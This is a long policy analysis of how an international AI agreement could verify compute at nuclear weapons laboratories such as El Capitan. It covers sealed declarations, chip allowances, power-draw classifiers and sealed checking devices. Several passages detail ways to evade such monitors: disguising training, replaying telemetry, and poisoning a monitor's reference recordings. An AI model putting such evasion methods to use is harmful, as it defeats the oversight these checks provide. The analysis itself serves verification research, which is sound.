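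Published proposals usually call for inspection. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips at first. The inspectors would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, and would visit less often once the chips had reliable tamper-resistant controls.

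China would learn how many chips a weapons laboratory machine such as Mission contains and roughly how much of its time goes to AI. Inspectors might also learn something about the weapons programme without seeing any code. For example, if El Capitan suddenly spent three months on one enormous simulation, they might guess that a warhead had developed a problem.

The laboratory could still cheat to some extent. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. El Capitan could complete a run of nearly that size in under ten minutes, so it could run thousands of small experiments aimed at better algorithms. The plan bans such research but relies on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers to detect it. Interviews would work badly at a weapons laboratory, where an employee who discussed classified projects with a foreign inspector would usually be committing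 a crime.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) advises states to keep AI hardware away from sites too sensitive for visitors. It argues that an inspector learns little from walking past racks of AI chips but may learn a lot from walking past advanced weapons. A laboratory could follow this advice by putting a new AI cluster in a separate building outside the secure area. Separation would help much less with El Capitan, because the most sensitive things there are the programs and data inside the machine.

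### Declaring the site and size without entry

The United States could instead declare El Capitan's location and chips but refuse to let anyone in. China could then calculate the most AI training the machine could do. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, El Capitan would perform about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the agreement banned only runs above 10^27 FLOP, an honest declaration would give China nearly all the reassurance it needed. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, the machine could complete about 55 runs of that size a year without China being able to detect them.

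The closest precedent for declaring military equipment without revealing everything about it is the exchange of data on nuclear missiles under the START treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), the 2010 treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. The two countries shared a database of the numbers, types and precise locations of their missiles and bombers, and notified each other of moves between declared sites.

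New START let the United States and Russia tell the public less than they told each other. Kristensen reported in *New START Data Exchange* that the two governments would exchange detailed lists twice a year, while American officials expected to publish only totals, which might be very general. An AI agreement could work similarly, with the United States giving China the number of GPUs in the Mission supercomputer under a confidentiality rule and publishing only a national total.

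Neither country had to explain how its warheads worked. When inspectors visited a missile base, the host could cover the re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, as long as the inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The host first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host couldn't predict which missile they would choose, so putting undeclared warheads on any of them risked detection.

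Missile declarations under New START were credible partly because inspectors could enter missile, submarine and bomber bases at short notice up to ten times a year, and storage sites, test ranges and similar facilities up to eight times. The treaty is good evidence that rivals will declare sensitive weapons, but weak evidence that they would believe a declaration they couldn't check. Satellites also helped to verify missile numbers, but they can't count the chips inside a building.

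The New START treaty didn't limit warheads in storage. Each country could tolerate the other's uncounted reserve because a stored warhead needs a missile or bomber to deliver it, and the treaty counted those. But a computer left out of an AI declaration can train a model without any declared equipment, and its owner can then copy the model to other machines.

The treaties also covered the use of weapons to a small extent. START I barred both countries from encrypting the data that missiles transmit during test flights. New START provided only for an exchange of data from up to five launches a year, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither side needed this data to check any of New START's limits. Two countries could similarly exchange the records of a few computing jobs each year. That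 might help their experts learn to read each other's records, but it would give them no information about the other jobs.

The precedent lapsed when New START expired in February 2026, which left the United States and Russia without a limit on strategic weapons for the first time in decades, as *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported in August that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks with Moscow were under way. The Kremlin was still complaining in late September that talks hadn't started, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). China was never a party to New START, so it has no such experience of giving the United States a list of its strategic weapons.

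### A sealed declaration

A state could also write a complete declaration now and prove later that the text hadn't changed. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) designed a way to do this for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites, and North Korea feared that it would become a target list if negotiations collapsed.

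Their method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. With a secure function, nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find two texts that produce the same string. The method has four steps:

1. The state writes an entry for each site and calculates its hash.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one string remains.
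3. It gives that string to the other country. The string is short enough to write on a piece of paper, but it commits the state to every entry.
4. To open one entry, the state hands over its text and the few hashes that connect it to the final string. The other country repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches. The remaining entries stay secret.

Each entry contains a secret random number. Without it, China could work out how many chips El Capitan has by hashing every plausible number until one matched the American entry. The list also has an entry for every point on a map grid, including empty places, so its length doesn't reveal how many sites the state has. For North Korea, the grid would have 151,200 points for perhaps 100 to 200 sites.

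The method can also help find sites missing from the list. If the United States suspected a building, it could give North Korea the coordinates and ask it to open that entry. If the entry listed a site, inspectors could visit later. If it was empty, they would need to check the building. An AI agreement could use the same procedure for the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, whose computers are almost unknown to outsiders. The United States could ask about one building in Mianyang without forcing China to reveal any other machine, though China would learn which building the United States suspected.

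El Capitan's address is public, so the United States would gain nothing by sealing it. The United States might gain more by sealing the machine's details in layers, which the method allows. One layer could give the number of chips, and a deeper one could contain records of the machine's jobs. The laboratory would seal new job records every day and later open the ones the other party selected.

A seal shows that a record hasn't been changed, but the record could have been false from the start. Harack and colleagues warn that the other party might not discover the lie until much later. This matters less for warheads, because they will still exist when inspectors come to count them. But a training run on El Capitan could pass 10^24 FLOP in about 16 hours, and the laboratory could then move the model elsewhere and record the job as a simulation. Sealed declarations are therefore much better suited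 to listing hardware than to showing how it was used.

It also matters who chooses which entries to open. Suppose a state listed 20 machines and lied about one. If the other party opened five entries at random, it would have a 25 per cent chance of finding the false one. If the state chose the order, it could leave that entry until last. Philippe and colleagues prefer random selection but expect that North Korea might want to choose the entries itself.

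The owner's main worry is that a rival could keep the sealed string and break it years later. In 2019, Philippe and colleagues knew of no successful attack that recovered the original text from a hash made with any function recommended by the US standards agency. Older functions had failed in a different way. With SHA-1, for example, researchers had produced two documents with the same hash, and a similar attack might let a dishonest state replace one declaration with another. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each country choose a hash function it trusts, and that the two functions be combined so that the seal holds if either is sound.

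Some newer designs would let a state prove facts about its sealed entries without opening them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that would show compliance with treaty limits while keeping the details secret. A state could use the same mathematics to prove that the chip counts in its sealed entries added up to less than an agreed cap. But the proof would cover only the numbers the state entered, and the state could have falsified them or left out a machine.

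UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes how a state could use sealed declarations even without a treaty. The state could promise to limit its missiles, use a publicly available random number generator to choose some silos, and let satellite images show that they were empty. The images would provide the independent check that Perry and Zhukov's proof lacks, but checking a computer would require someone to go inside the building.

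States may resist even a sealed list. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposed sealed lists for warheads because most states were reluctant to make any baseline declaration. A weapons laboratory might be more willing to submit a sealed count of the chips it owns than sealed records of its work.

### How large could an uninspected allowance be?

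An agreement could leave some machines uninspected and limit their combined size. Negotiators would calculate a safe limit by dividing the largest hidden training run they were willing to risk by the amount of training one chip could do in the time available.

One H100-equivalent performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would perform about 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. To keep a hidden run below 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, the allowance would have to be:

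10^25 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 800 H100-equivalents

10^27 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 79,000 H100-equivalents

El Capitan has a capacity of about 44,000 H100-equivalents, which fits within the larger allowance but is 55 times the smaller one of 800. Even Venado, at about 2,600, is more than three times the smaller allowance. That allowance would permit a machine up to about seven times the size of Matrix, Livermore's unclassified AI cluster.

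These figures depend on how long a laboratory could keep a run going and how efficiently it used its chips. A laboratory that continued for two years could do twice as much training. It could also use 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast as 16-bit on both an H100 and El Capitan's chips. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation when they estimate the cost of training runs.

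| Largest hidden run | Allowance: 16-bit, 40%, one year | Allowance: 16-bit, 40%, two years | Allowance: 8-bit, 50%, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | 40 | 32 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 800 | 400 | 320 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 |

The allowances are measured in H100-equivalents, and El Capitan fits within only one of them, the 79,000 allowed for a one-year run in 16-bit arithmetic. A cautious negotiator would probably not rely on that figure, since a state willing to break the agreement could also extend the run beyond a year or use 8-bit arithmetic.

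The lower limit that Scher and colleagues set for further training of existing models, 10^23 FLOP, would reduce the allowance to about eight H100-equivalents.

Negotiators need to know the amount of uninspected computing much more than its share of the total, which can be misleading. Harack and colleagues consider a case in which inspectors can perfectly verify 80 per cent of a country's computing and none of the rest, and conclude that whether this is acceptable depends on the agreement's purpose. If inspectors couldn't see 20 per cent of El Capitan, the hidden part would have a capacity of about 8,800 H100-equivalents and could perform eleven runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year.

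An agreement could limit uninspected time instead of uninspected chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its work, and inspectors check enough of it to establish that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a banned run. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, which El Capitan could reach in 6.6 days, the laboratory would have to account for more than 98 per cent of the year, which would be almost as intrusive as full inspection. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, it wouldn't have to account for any of the year, because a run that size would take El Capitan more than a year.

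For the United States, the main drawback of a cap on chips is that it would also restrict weapons simulation. The same chips can run weapons simulations and train AI models, so the cap would have to cover all of them. Under a cap of 79,000 H100-equivalents, Livermore couldn't replace El Capitan with a machine twice as large, even if the new machine were never used to train a model.

The other party would also have to trust the count. If inspectors couldn't enter the laboratory, they might have to rely on factory and delivery records. These would be fairly good evidence for chips made by TSMC, but much weaker evidence for Chinese processors made outside TSMC's supply chain.

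### How better algorithms and pooled sites erode a cap

A cap that was safe at first would not stay safe. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep hidden models below a fixed level of ability, negotiators would have to lower the cap at the same rate.

| Years after the agreement starts | Allowance for an initial limit of 10^25 FLOP | Allowance for an initial limit of 10^27 FLOP |
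|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 79,000 |
| 1 | 260 | 26,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 8,800 |
| 3 | 30 | 2,900 |

At that rate, El Capitan would exceed the larger allowance after just over six months. The United States would then have to open it to inspection, remove some of its chips or persuade China to tolerate more capable hidden models. Meanwhile, the weapons laboratories would be buying larger machines.

The threefold rate is a historical average, and progress can come in jumps. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer design behind modern language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump that large would cut a safe allowance from 79,000 to about 11,000, roughly the capacity of LineShine.

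Scher and colleagues would slow this process by banning research into more efficient training. The allowance would be safe only if that ban worked, but it would also make the ban harder to enforce, because an uninspected laboratory would be a good place to do the research in secret.

A separate problem is that several sites could pool their computers through distributed training, working on one model over a network. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. Sixteen exempt sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each could reach 10^27 FLOP in about a year. If the agreement gave each of the three American weapons laboratories its own allowance of 800 H100-equivalents, together they could pass 10^25 FLOP in four months.

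Training across several sites may be less efficient than training at one. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that the loss will be small, to test their proposals under difficult conditions. An agreement could mostly avoid the problem by capping each country's total uninspected capacity and letting the government divide it between sites.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the network connections of each group of chips. A group of 128 could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send out a model's answers but too slow for training a model across groups. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables, which the owner of an exempt machine wants to avoid. The restriction would also severely impair El Capitan's weapons simulations, which need thousands of chips to exchange data quickly.

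A state could also combine its exempt machines with hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. If negotiators thought a rival might be hiding 30,000, they should subtract that from the 79,000. The remaining 49,000 would barely cover El Capitan.

### Complete exclusion

Under a broad exclusion like those in the nuclear-weapon states' IAEA agreements, the United States could leave El Capitan off its register without disclosing its size or other details. This would protect the machine's secrets from inspectors better than any other arrangement. China could still use the public figures for El Capitan, but it would not have such figures for future machines if the laboratories stopped publishing them.

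The larger danger is that a broad exclusion would make hidden machines legal. Suppose American satellites found an unlisted data centre in Sichuan. If China had promised to declare every machine, even in a sealed list, leaving this one out would break the agreement. If the agreement let China exclude any military site, China could reply that the building was exempt, and the United States would have learned only that it existed. An exclusion limited to named sites would avoid this, though China still wouldn't know what the United States was doing inside the American sites on the list.

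An exclusion would also weaken the tracking of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking successful only if all new chips that could contribute to a violation end up in monitored facilities. Chips could legally go to an excluded laboratory, where monitoring would stop. Other parties could record how many chips the laboratory received, but not whether it later moved them elsewhere.

The United States would have to accept the same uncertainty about China's machines. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary submission of chips because they expect each country to assume that the other is holding some back, which could undermine the whole agreement. An exclusion for weapons laboratories would be narrower than a voluntary system, but without a size limit it would invite the same suspicion.

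Harack and colleagues suggest a more limited form of exclusion, in which a state could ask at the start of an agreement to exempt a small number of sites or workloads from some kinds of scrutiny. The parties could reduce the number over time. The requests would give rivals a rough idea of how much computing was going to military AI. Such exemptions could help to get an agreement started, but they are less promising for a weapons laboratory, whose secrets won't be any less sensitive when the exemption ends.

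### What the proposals would require

The plan by Scher and colleagues leaves almost no room for an uninspected weapons machine, because it would ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The main text of their paper contains no exemption for weapons laboratories and doesn't discuss how inspectors would work in one. Their draft treaty would allow lighter physical access at sensitive sites, but those sites would still be monitored.

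The research restrictions exempt safe, narrow uses of AI, such as self-driving cars. Los Alamos might argue that a model trained only on the behaviour of metals under pressure is equally narrow. China would have to examine the model or its training data to confirm this, and it might not regard improving warheads as a safe use.

Harack and colleagues assume that future agreements may need to verify even very sensitive uses of AI, including those by militaries and intelligence agencies. They propose automated checks that would keep the underlying data secret. They concede that only limited agreements may be possible where security concerns are extreme, but suggest that even aggregate figures could help. For El Capitan, this might be the share of its time spent on AI each month.

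Harack and colleagues suggest putting military AI chips in shipping containers, though they call the idea speculative. Both countries would inspect a container before its owner moved it to a secret location, and sensors would then monitor it remotely. Hiding the location would not help with El Capitan, a weapons laboratory's machine whose work is secret but whose location is public. The containers would also be impractical for a machine of this size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 12-metre container holds about 100 H100-equivalents, so El Capitan's capacity would fill about 440 containers, and the chips would lose the fast connections that weapons simulations need.

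Other proposals would be more permissive, at least in their limits on training. Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposed ban implies an allowance of about 800 H100-equivalents, and the bans proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre imply about 79,000. El Capitan would fit within the larger allowance, but Miotti and colleagues also propose a speed limit that would ban it. Negotiators couldn't calculate an allowance from the four proposals that have no numerical limits.

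Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of policies includes no exemption for weapons laboratories or other military sites. This is only weak evidence that the proposals would include such sites, because the comparison covers enforcement methods and wouldn't necessarily list exceptions. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't examine disputes over sovereignty or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. But their basic principle is that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be controlled. By that standard, a strict agreement would have to cover El Capitan, whatever its owner used it for.

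## Could inspectors check a classified machine without learning weapons secrets?

Inspectors could probably count the chips in a classified machine without learning much about weapons, but confirming that it had done only permitted work would be much harder. Experiments in 2026 showed that the electric current a chip draws can reveal AI training with few errors, but the researchers measured one chip at a time and did not test a real weapons simulation. The more promising designs would process measurements inside a sealed device and release only a short answer. The device would still need examples of the secret work, or a good substitute for them.

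### Telling training from simulation

At Livermore, an inspector would have to distinguish banned AI training from permitted weapons simulation. The laboratory would want to keep the programs and data secret, and perhaps also the number of chips each job used and how long it ran.

War on the Rocks points out that inspection is hardest where banned and permitted work share a facility. A missile silo has one obvious purpose, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. El Capitan presents a similar problem because its chips can train a language model one week and simulate a warhead the next.

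The laboratory would also fear that any measuring equipment was recording secrets, and the inspector would fear that the laboratory had rigged it.

### Counting chips under managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for inspecting a site without seeing everything in it. A member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection at short notice, which Wasil and colleagues suggest as a model for data centres. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can manage the inspectors' access. Under the convention's verification annex, it may remove papers, cover equipment, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is unrelated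 to a violation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex lets an inspected state log off its computers and cover them. This barely hinders chemical weapons inspectors, since their best evidence is in the tanks and pipes. At Livermore, inspectors would be there to check the computer itself, so the same measures could hide the evidence they need.

Managed access would work better for counting the hardware than for checking how it is used. The laboratory could stop its classified jobs, blank the screens and cover nearby equipment. Inspectors would then open randomly chosen nodes of El Capitan and compare the chips with the declared types and serial numbers. If 5 per cent of the nodes held undeclared or faster chips, opening 60 nodes would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

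Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres in less than a year, because the work needs no new technology. They also propose pointing security cameras at the chips and jointly monitoring the doors, so that nobody could bring in more chips between visits. A weapons laboratory would find permanent foreign cameras much harder to accept than a visit of a few days.

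Counting El Capitan's chips also wouldn't reveal a second machine in another building. A rival could request a challenge inspection of that building, but states are reluctant to make the accusation that such a request implies. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, notes that challenge inspections have gone unused when a great power protected the suspected violator. It proposes that unusual computing patterns should trigger an inspection automatically. That would remove the need for an accusation, but a false alarm could send Chinese inspectors to Los Alamos.

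### What electric current reveals about a chip's work

In each training step, the model processes some data, and the program works out how each parameter contributed to the error and then updates the parameters. Inference, or running a finished model, involves only the first of these three phases. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so its arithmetic circuits do less and it briefly draws less current. A sensor on the power cable can detect this dip.

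In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 language models, or did one of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, labelled the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before.

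Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, such as slowing it down or mixing it with decoy inference. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had seen the other three but not that one. For three of the disguises, it caught training at least 99 per cent of the time. In the fourth, they trained only a small set of extra parameters and surrounded each update with decoys. The classifier caught 48 to 88 per cent of these recordings, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule to check for the dip.

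Disguising a training run cut its speed by between 28 and 69 per cent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures. With the same slowdown, a run of 10^24 FLOP on El Capitan would take between 22 and 52 hours instead of 16. A laboratory that wanted to cheat could easily accept that delay.

A cheaper method uses the readings that a chip reports about itself, such as its power and temperature. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) detected hidden training with about 98 per cent accuracy across nine types of GPU, though detection fell to 43 per cent for the hardest disguise. The larger problem is that the chip's owner controls the software that reports the readings, so a laboratory could record them during a permitted job and replay them during a banned one. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe avoids this because it belongs to the inspector,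 but someone has to install and guard it.

### The November 2026 experiment

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach. Instead of teaching a program what training looks like, he taught it what the declared work looks like and had it flag everything else. The method has four steps:

1. Record the current while the chip does its declared work. In this experiment the chip read prompts, generated text or sat idle.
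2. Cut the recording into five-second windows and describe each one with 25 measurements of its pattern.
3. Give each window a score for how unusual it is, and set a threshold that about 5 per cent of a separate set of declared windows exceed.
4. Raise an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

Kimpson recorded the electrical current drawn by one H200 chip for 23.4 hours while it ran a small model with 168 million parameters. His method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training hidden in five different ways. On the test day, he hid bursts of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes in declared inference. The method caught all 188 bursts that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated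 text for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip could be much higher.

The monitor's weak point is its reference, the recordings of declared work. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the monitor's threshold. The monitor then missed every window of a hidden run in which training and inference shared the chip. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have had no warning. Testing it with ordinary training wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because it still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training.

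### Why weapons simulations are a harder test

Neither experiment with a current probe included a full simulation program. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI tasks were mostly short, repetitive operations such as sorting numbers, copying memory and multiplying matrices. A weapons program combines many such operations over hours or days and pauses to save its results. Some of those pauses might look like the dip in current during a training update. Unlike the H200, El Capitan's chips include a conventional processor, which a probe on the power supply would probably pick up too.

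Kimpson's monitor signalled an alarm for 99.8 per cent of the 57 minutes when the chip did undeclared non-AI work. He designed it to flag any work outside the declaration, so an alarm doesn't show what that work was. The scores for training and non-AI work fell in the same range, so an inspector couldn't use them to tell the two apart.

Livermore would therefore have to provide a recording of every weapons program it planned to run, and convince the inspector that no training took place during the recordings. The obvious way is to show the inspector the code. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to AI companies' code, but American law bars such access to Restricted Data.

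A classifier like Gargiulo and Kulp's looks like a better fit, because it detects whether the chip is training and doesn't need a recording of each permitted program. Kimpson's own version raised no alarms during the same 57 minutes, but it had been trained on earlier recordings of similar non-AI work on the same chip. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to his data, one wrongly flagged every window of prompt reading as training, and the other missed one of the hidden runs. Inspectors would have little reason to trust a classifier on weapons programs that weren't in its training data.

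Unclassified programs might fill part of this gap. Inspectors could read the code of these programs, record the current they draw on Tuolumne, which uses the same chips as El Capitan, and train a classifier on the recordings. The laboratory could test privately whether secret programs draw current in a similar way, but inspectors would have to trust its result.

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but that rate would produce about 5,000 alarms an hour across El Capitan's 44,544 chips. Because a large training run would require thousands of chips working together, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips showed signs of training together. Nobody has yet tested such a rule on a machine of this size.

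The probe could also reveal weapons secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a GPU. A detailed recording of a weapons program might similarly show how many steps it takes or which methods it uses. A cruder sensor would reduce this risk with little loss of accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was still about 95 per cent accurate when they kept only one in every 256 measurements.

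### Measuring a whole machine

Inspectors could avoid putting a probe on every chip by metering larger units. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the equipment that supplies each server. They would estimate the total computation from the energy used:

operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The number of operations a computer performs per joule depends on the type of work, which is what the inspector wants to find out. On the 64-bit TOP500 test, El Capitan performs about 61 billion operations per joule. It runs about nine times faster on the mixed-precision test, which would be about 560 billion operations per joule if it draws similar power on both. The same meter reading could therefore come from a day of simulation or from a day of training with nine times as many operations. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a measurement may leave several possible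 workloads, and would have the owner show the results of one of them, but at a weapons laboratory those results would be secret.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power record allows. The limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can re-run the declared work, which isn't possible with secret weapons programs. El Capitan would need a very tight limit, because a run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a year would take less than 2 per cent of the machine's time. An estimate with a 5 per cent margin of error couldn't rule out such a run.

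A single power meter for the whole building would be even less intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers used a tracking method borrowed from sonar to look for the regular pattern that training creates in a data centre's total power use. They could detect training hidden among declared inference, but they tested the method only on simulated power records. Scher and Thiergart warn that large non-AI jobs in the same building would make such measurements ineffective. The secure facility that houses El Capitan had ten other machines in about 2025, mainly for simulation.

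### Network taps and sealed rooms

A network tap copies the data passing between chips or servers. It could give an inspector much better evidence than a power meter, but the copied data would include pieces of the weapons calculation.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a way to use taps without handing over the data. Each tap would calculate hashes of the traffic, the same kind of short strings that seal a secret declaration. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the laboratory would keep the data. Later, the inspector would choose some hashes at random, and the laboratory would put the matching data into a sealed computer system with no outside connections. That system would check the data against the hashes, test whether the work followed the rules, and release an answer in a format both sides had agreed on.

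In the working draft's design, confidential data never leaves the monitored site. This suits a weapons laboratory better than the design by Harack and colleagues, which would send the encrypted data to a data centre in a neutral country for checking. The United States would be very unlikely to send weapons data abroad, even encrypted.

The sealed system would still have to read the data to test it. The draft assumes that neither country will trust advanced chips made by the other, so each would want to repeat the check on its own hardware. A Chinese-made processor might therefore handle fragments of American weapons code inside a locked room at Livermore. The laboratory could keep the processor afterwards and control every wire leaving the room. Its security officers might still object, because they would need to be sure the short answer carried no hidden message.

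The test is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues list how to confirm from network traffic that a cluster ran only the work its owner claimed as an open research problem. Their draft focuses on AI workloads, for which a checker can repeat a piece of training or inference and compare the results. Somebody would have to develop an equivalent test for weapons simulations.

### Options for work that isn't AI

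Baker and colleagues list a few ways to handle non-AI work in a data centre that inspectors monitor for AI. They had ordinary commercial and scientific jobs in mind, and each option has problems at a weapons laboratory.

| Option | Difficulty at a weapons laboratory |
|---|---|
| Run the work on chips that aren't specialised for AI | The laboratory would lose the speed of El Capitan's GPUs |
| Do the task with a neural network, and verify it as AI | Training the network might itself exceed the limit |
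| Re-run parts of the work to check the claim | The checking system would need the secret program |
| Classify the work from its code, data movement or cluster design | The code is secret, and data movement may reveal some of it |
| Let inspectors examine the work openly | This is possible only for unclassified simulations |

The first option would give the clearest answer if the treaty covered only AI accelerators. It would also be expensive, because the United States has spent years moving its weapons programs onto GPUs. And LineShine can train AI models without GPUs, so inspectors couldn't rule out AI training just because a machine had none.

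Data movement between chips is a more promising signal. In many physical simulations, each chip handles one region of space and mainly exchanges data with chips handling neighbouring regions. In large training runs, chips usually combine their results across the whole group after every step. A sealed device could check for that regular, machine-wide exchange without reading the contents of any message.

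The amount of data sent between chips is less useful than the pattern. Scher and Thiergart calculated that a group of 128 H100s helping to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would have to send about 131 gigabytes a second to the other groups. The same group running the finished model would need to receive only about 85 kilobytes of text a second. This difference makes it easy to tell training from inference. But simulations also send large amounts of data between chips, so heavy traffic wouldn't prove that El Capitan was training a model. A cheating laboratory could also rearrange its training to look more like a simulation, and nobody has measured how much this would slow the training.

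### A device that shows only a green or red light

Since the 1990s, nuclear experts have worked on a similar problem: how to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead without revealing the warhead's design. The radiation from a warhead shows what it contains, but a full measurement also reveals details of how it is built. The experts' solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria, shows a green or red light, and deletes the data.

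Some of these devices check for agreed properties, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a template recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the first kind from 1996 to 2002 but never put them into regular use.

Kimpson compares his reference recordings to a warhead template, for which the hard part is proving that the original object is authentic. His results show that a laboratory could keep the monitor from detecting training by slipping 90 seconds of it into the recording session. Inspectors would not need a template of each weapons program if the device checked for agreed properties instead. For example, it might show green unless more than a thousand chips appeared to be training together for over an hour. The device would still need a classifier that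 worked on secret programs.

Both the inspectors and the site's owner would have to trust the devices used for the inspection. Baker and colleagues propose copying a practice from nuclear safeguards, in which a site's owner may take apart a random sample of the inspectors' devices to look for unauthorised functions. Inspectors would read the results at the site, under the owner's supervision, so the devices wouldn't need to transmit anything.

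An information barrier would be harder to use on a computer than on a warhead. A warhead stays the same, so inspectors can measure it once and seal the container. El Capitan's programs change, so it would need monitoring all year, and the laboratory would have to explain every alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear evidence in stages, first asking for clarification, then checking the suspicious area more closely, and eventually asking to see more of the work or to have the machine switched off. At a weapons laboratory, the later stages would expose secrets or stop work on the stockpile. The United States would probably accept an information barrier only if false alarms were very rare, but tuning it to avoid them would make it more likely to miss hidden training.

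### AI data centres on nuclear sites

Verification researchers Scher and Thiergart, like Harack and colleagues, advise avoiding the problem by keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites. They would also keep AI chips out of buildings that house other kinds of computing, so that inspectors could measure a whole building's power use without non-AI work distorting the reading.

In April 2025, the US Department of Energy named 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centres, including Los Alamos, Sandia and the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles warheads. In July, it chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina for the first projects. The department wanted private companies to build the data centres and aimed to have them operating by the end of 2027.

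Two of the four sites do nuclear weapons work, though none of them designs weapons. The Oak Ridge reservation includes the Y-12 plant, and Savannah River supplies tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads. An American official could cite this work as a reason to keep foreign inspectors away from a commercial data centre at either site.

That would be a weak reason if the department planned the sites well. Savannah River covers about 800 square kilometres, so a data centre there could be many kilometres from the tritium plant and have its own gate and road. The IAEA has already inspected material in one part of Y-12 without access to the rest. Planning the fences and routes before construction would be much cheaper than adding them after signing a treaty. Sharing a building or a network with weapons work would be a more serious obstacle than sharing a large site.

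### Can a laboratory separate AI from simulation?

The laboratories already separate some of their machines by secrecy rather than by type of work. A rule banning all AI from simulation machines would split up work that the laboratories are deliberately combining. At Los Alamos, for example, URSA's AI agents launch the simulations.

A narrower rule might be practical. Scientists could run finished models on El Capitan, including models that guide a simulation, but would have to do all large training on a separate, declared machine. Any large training run on El Capitan would then break the agreement, so inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a model trained there was a harmless model of metals or a general-purpose one.

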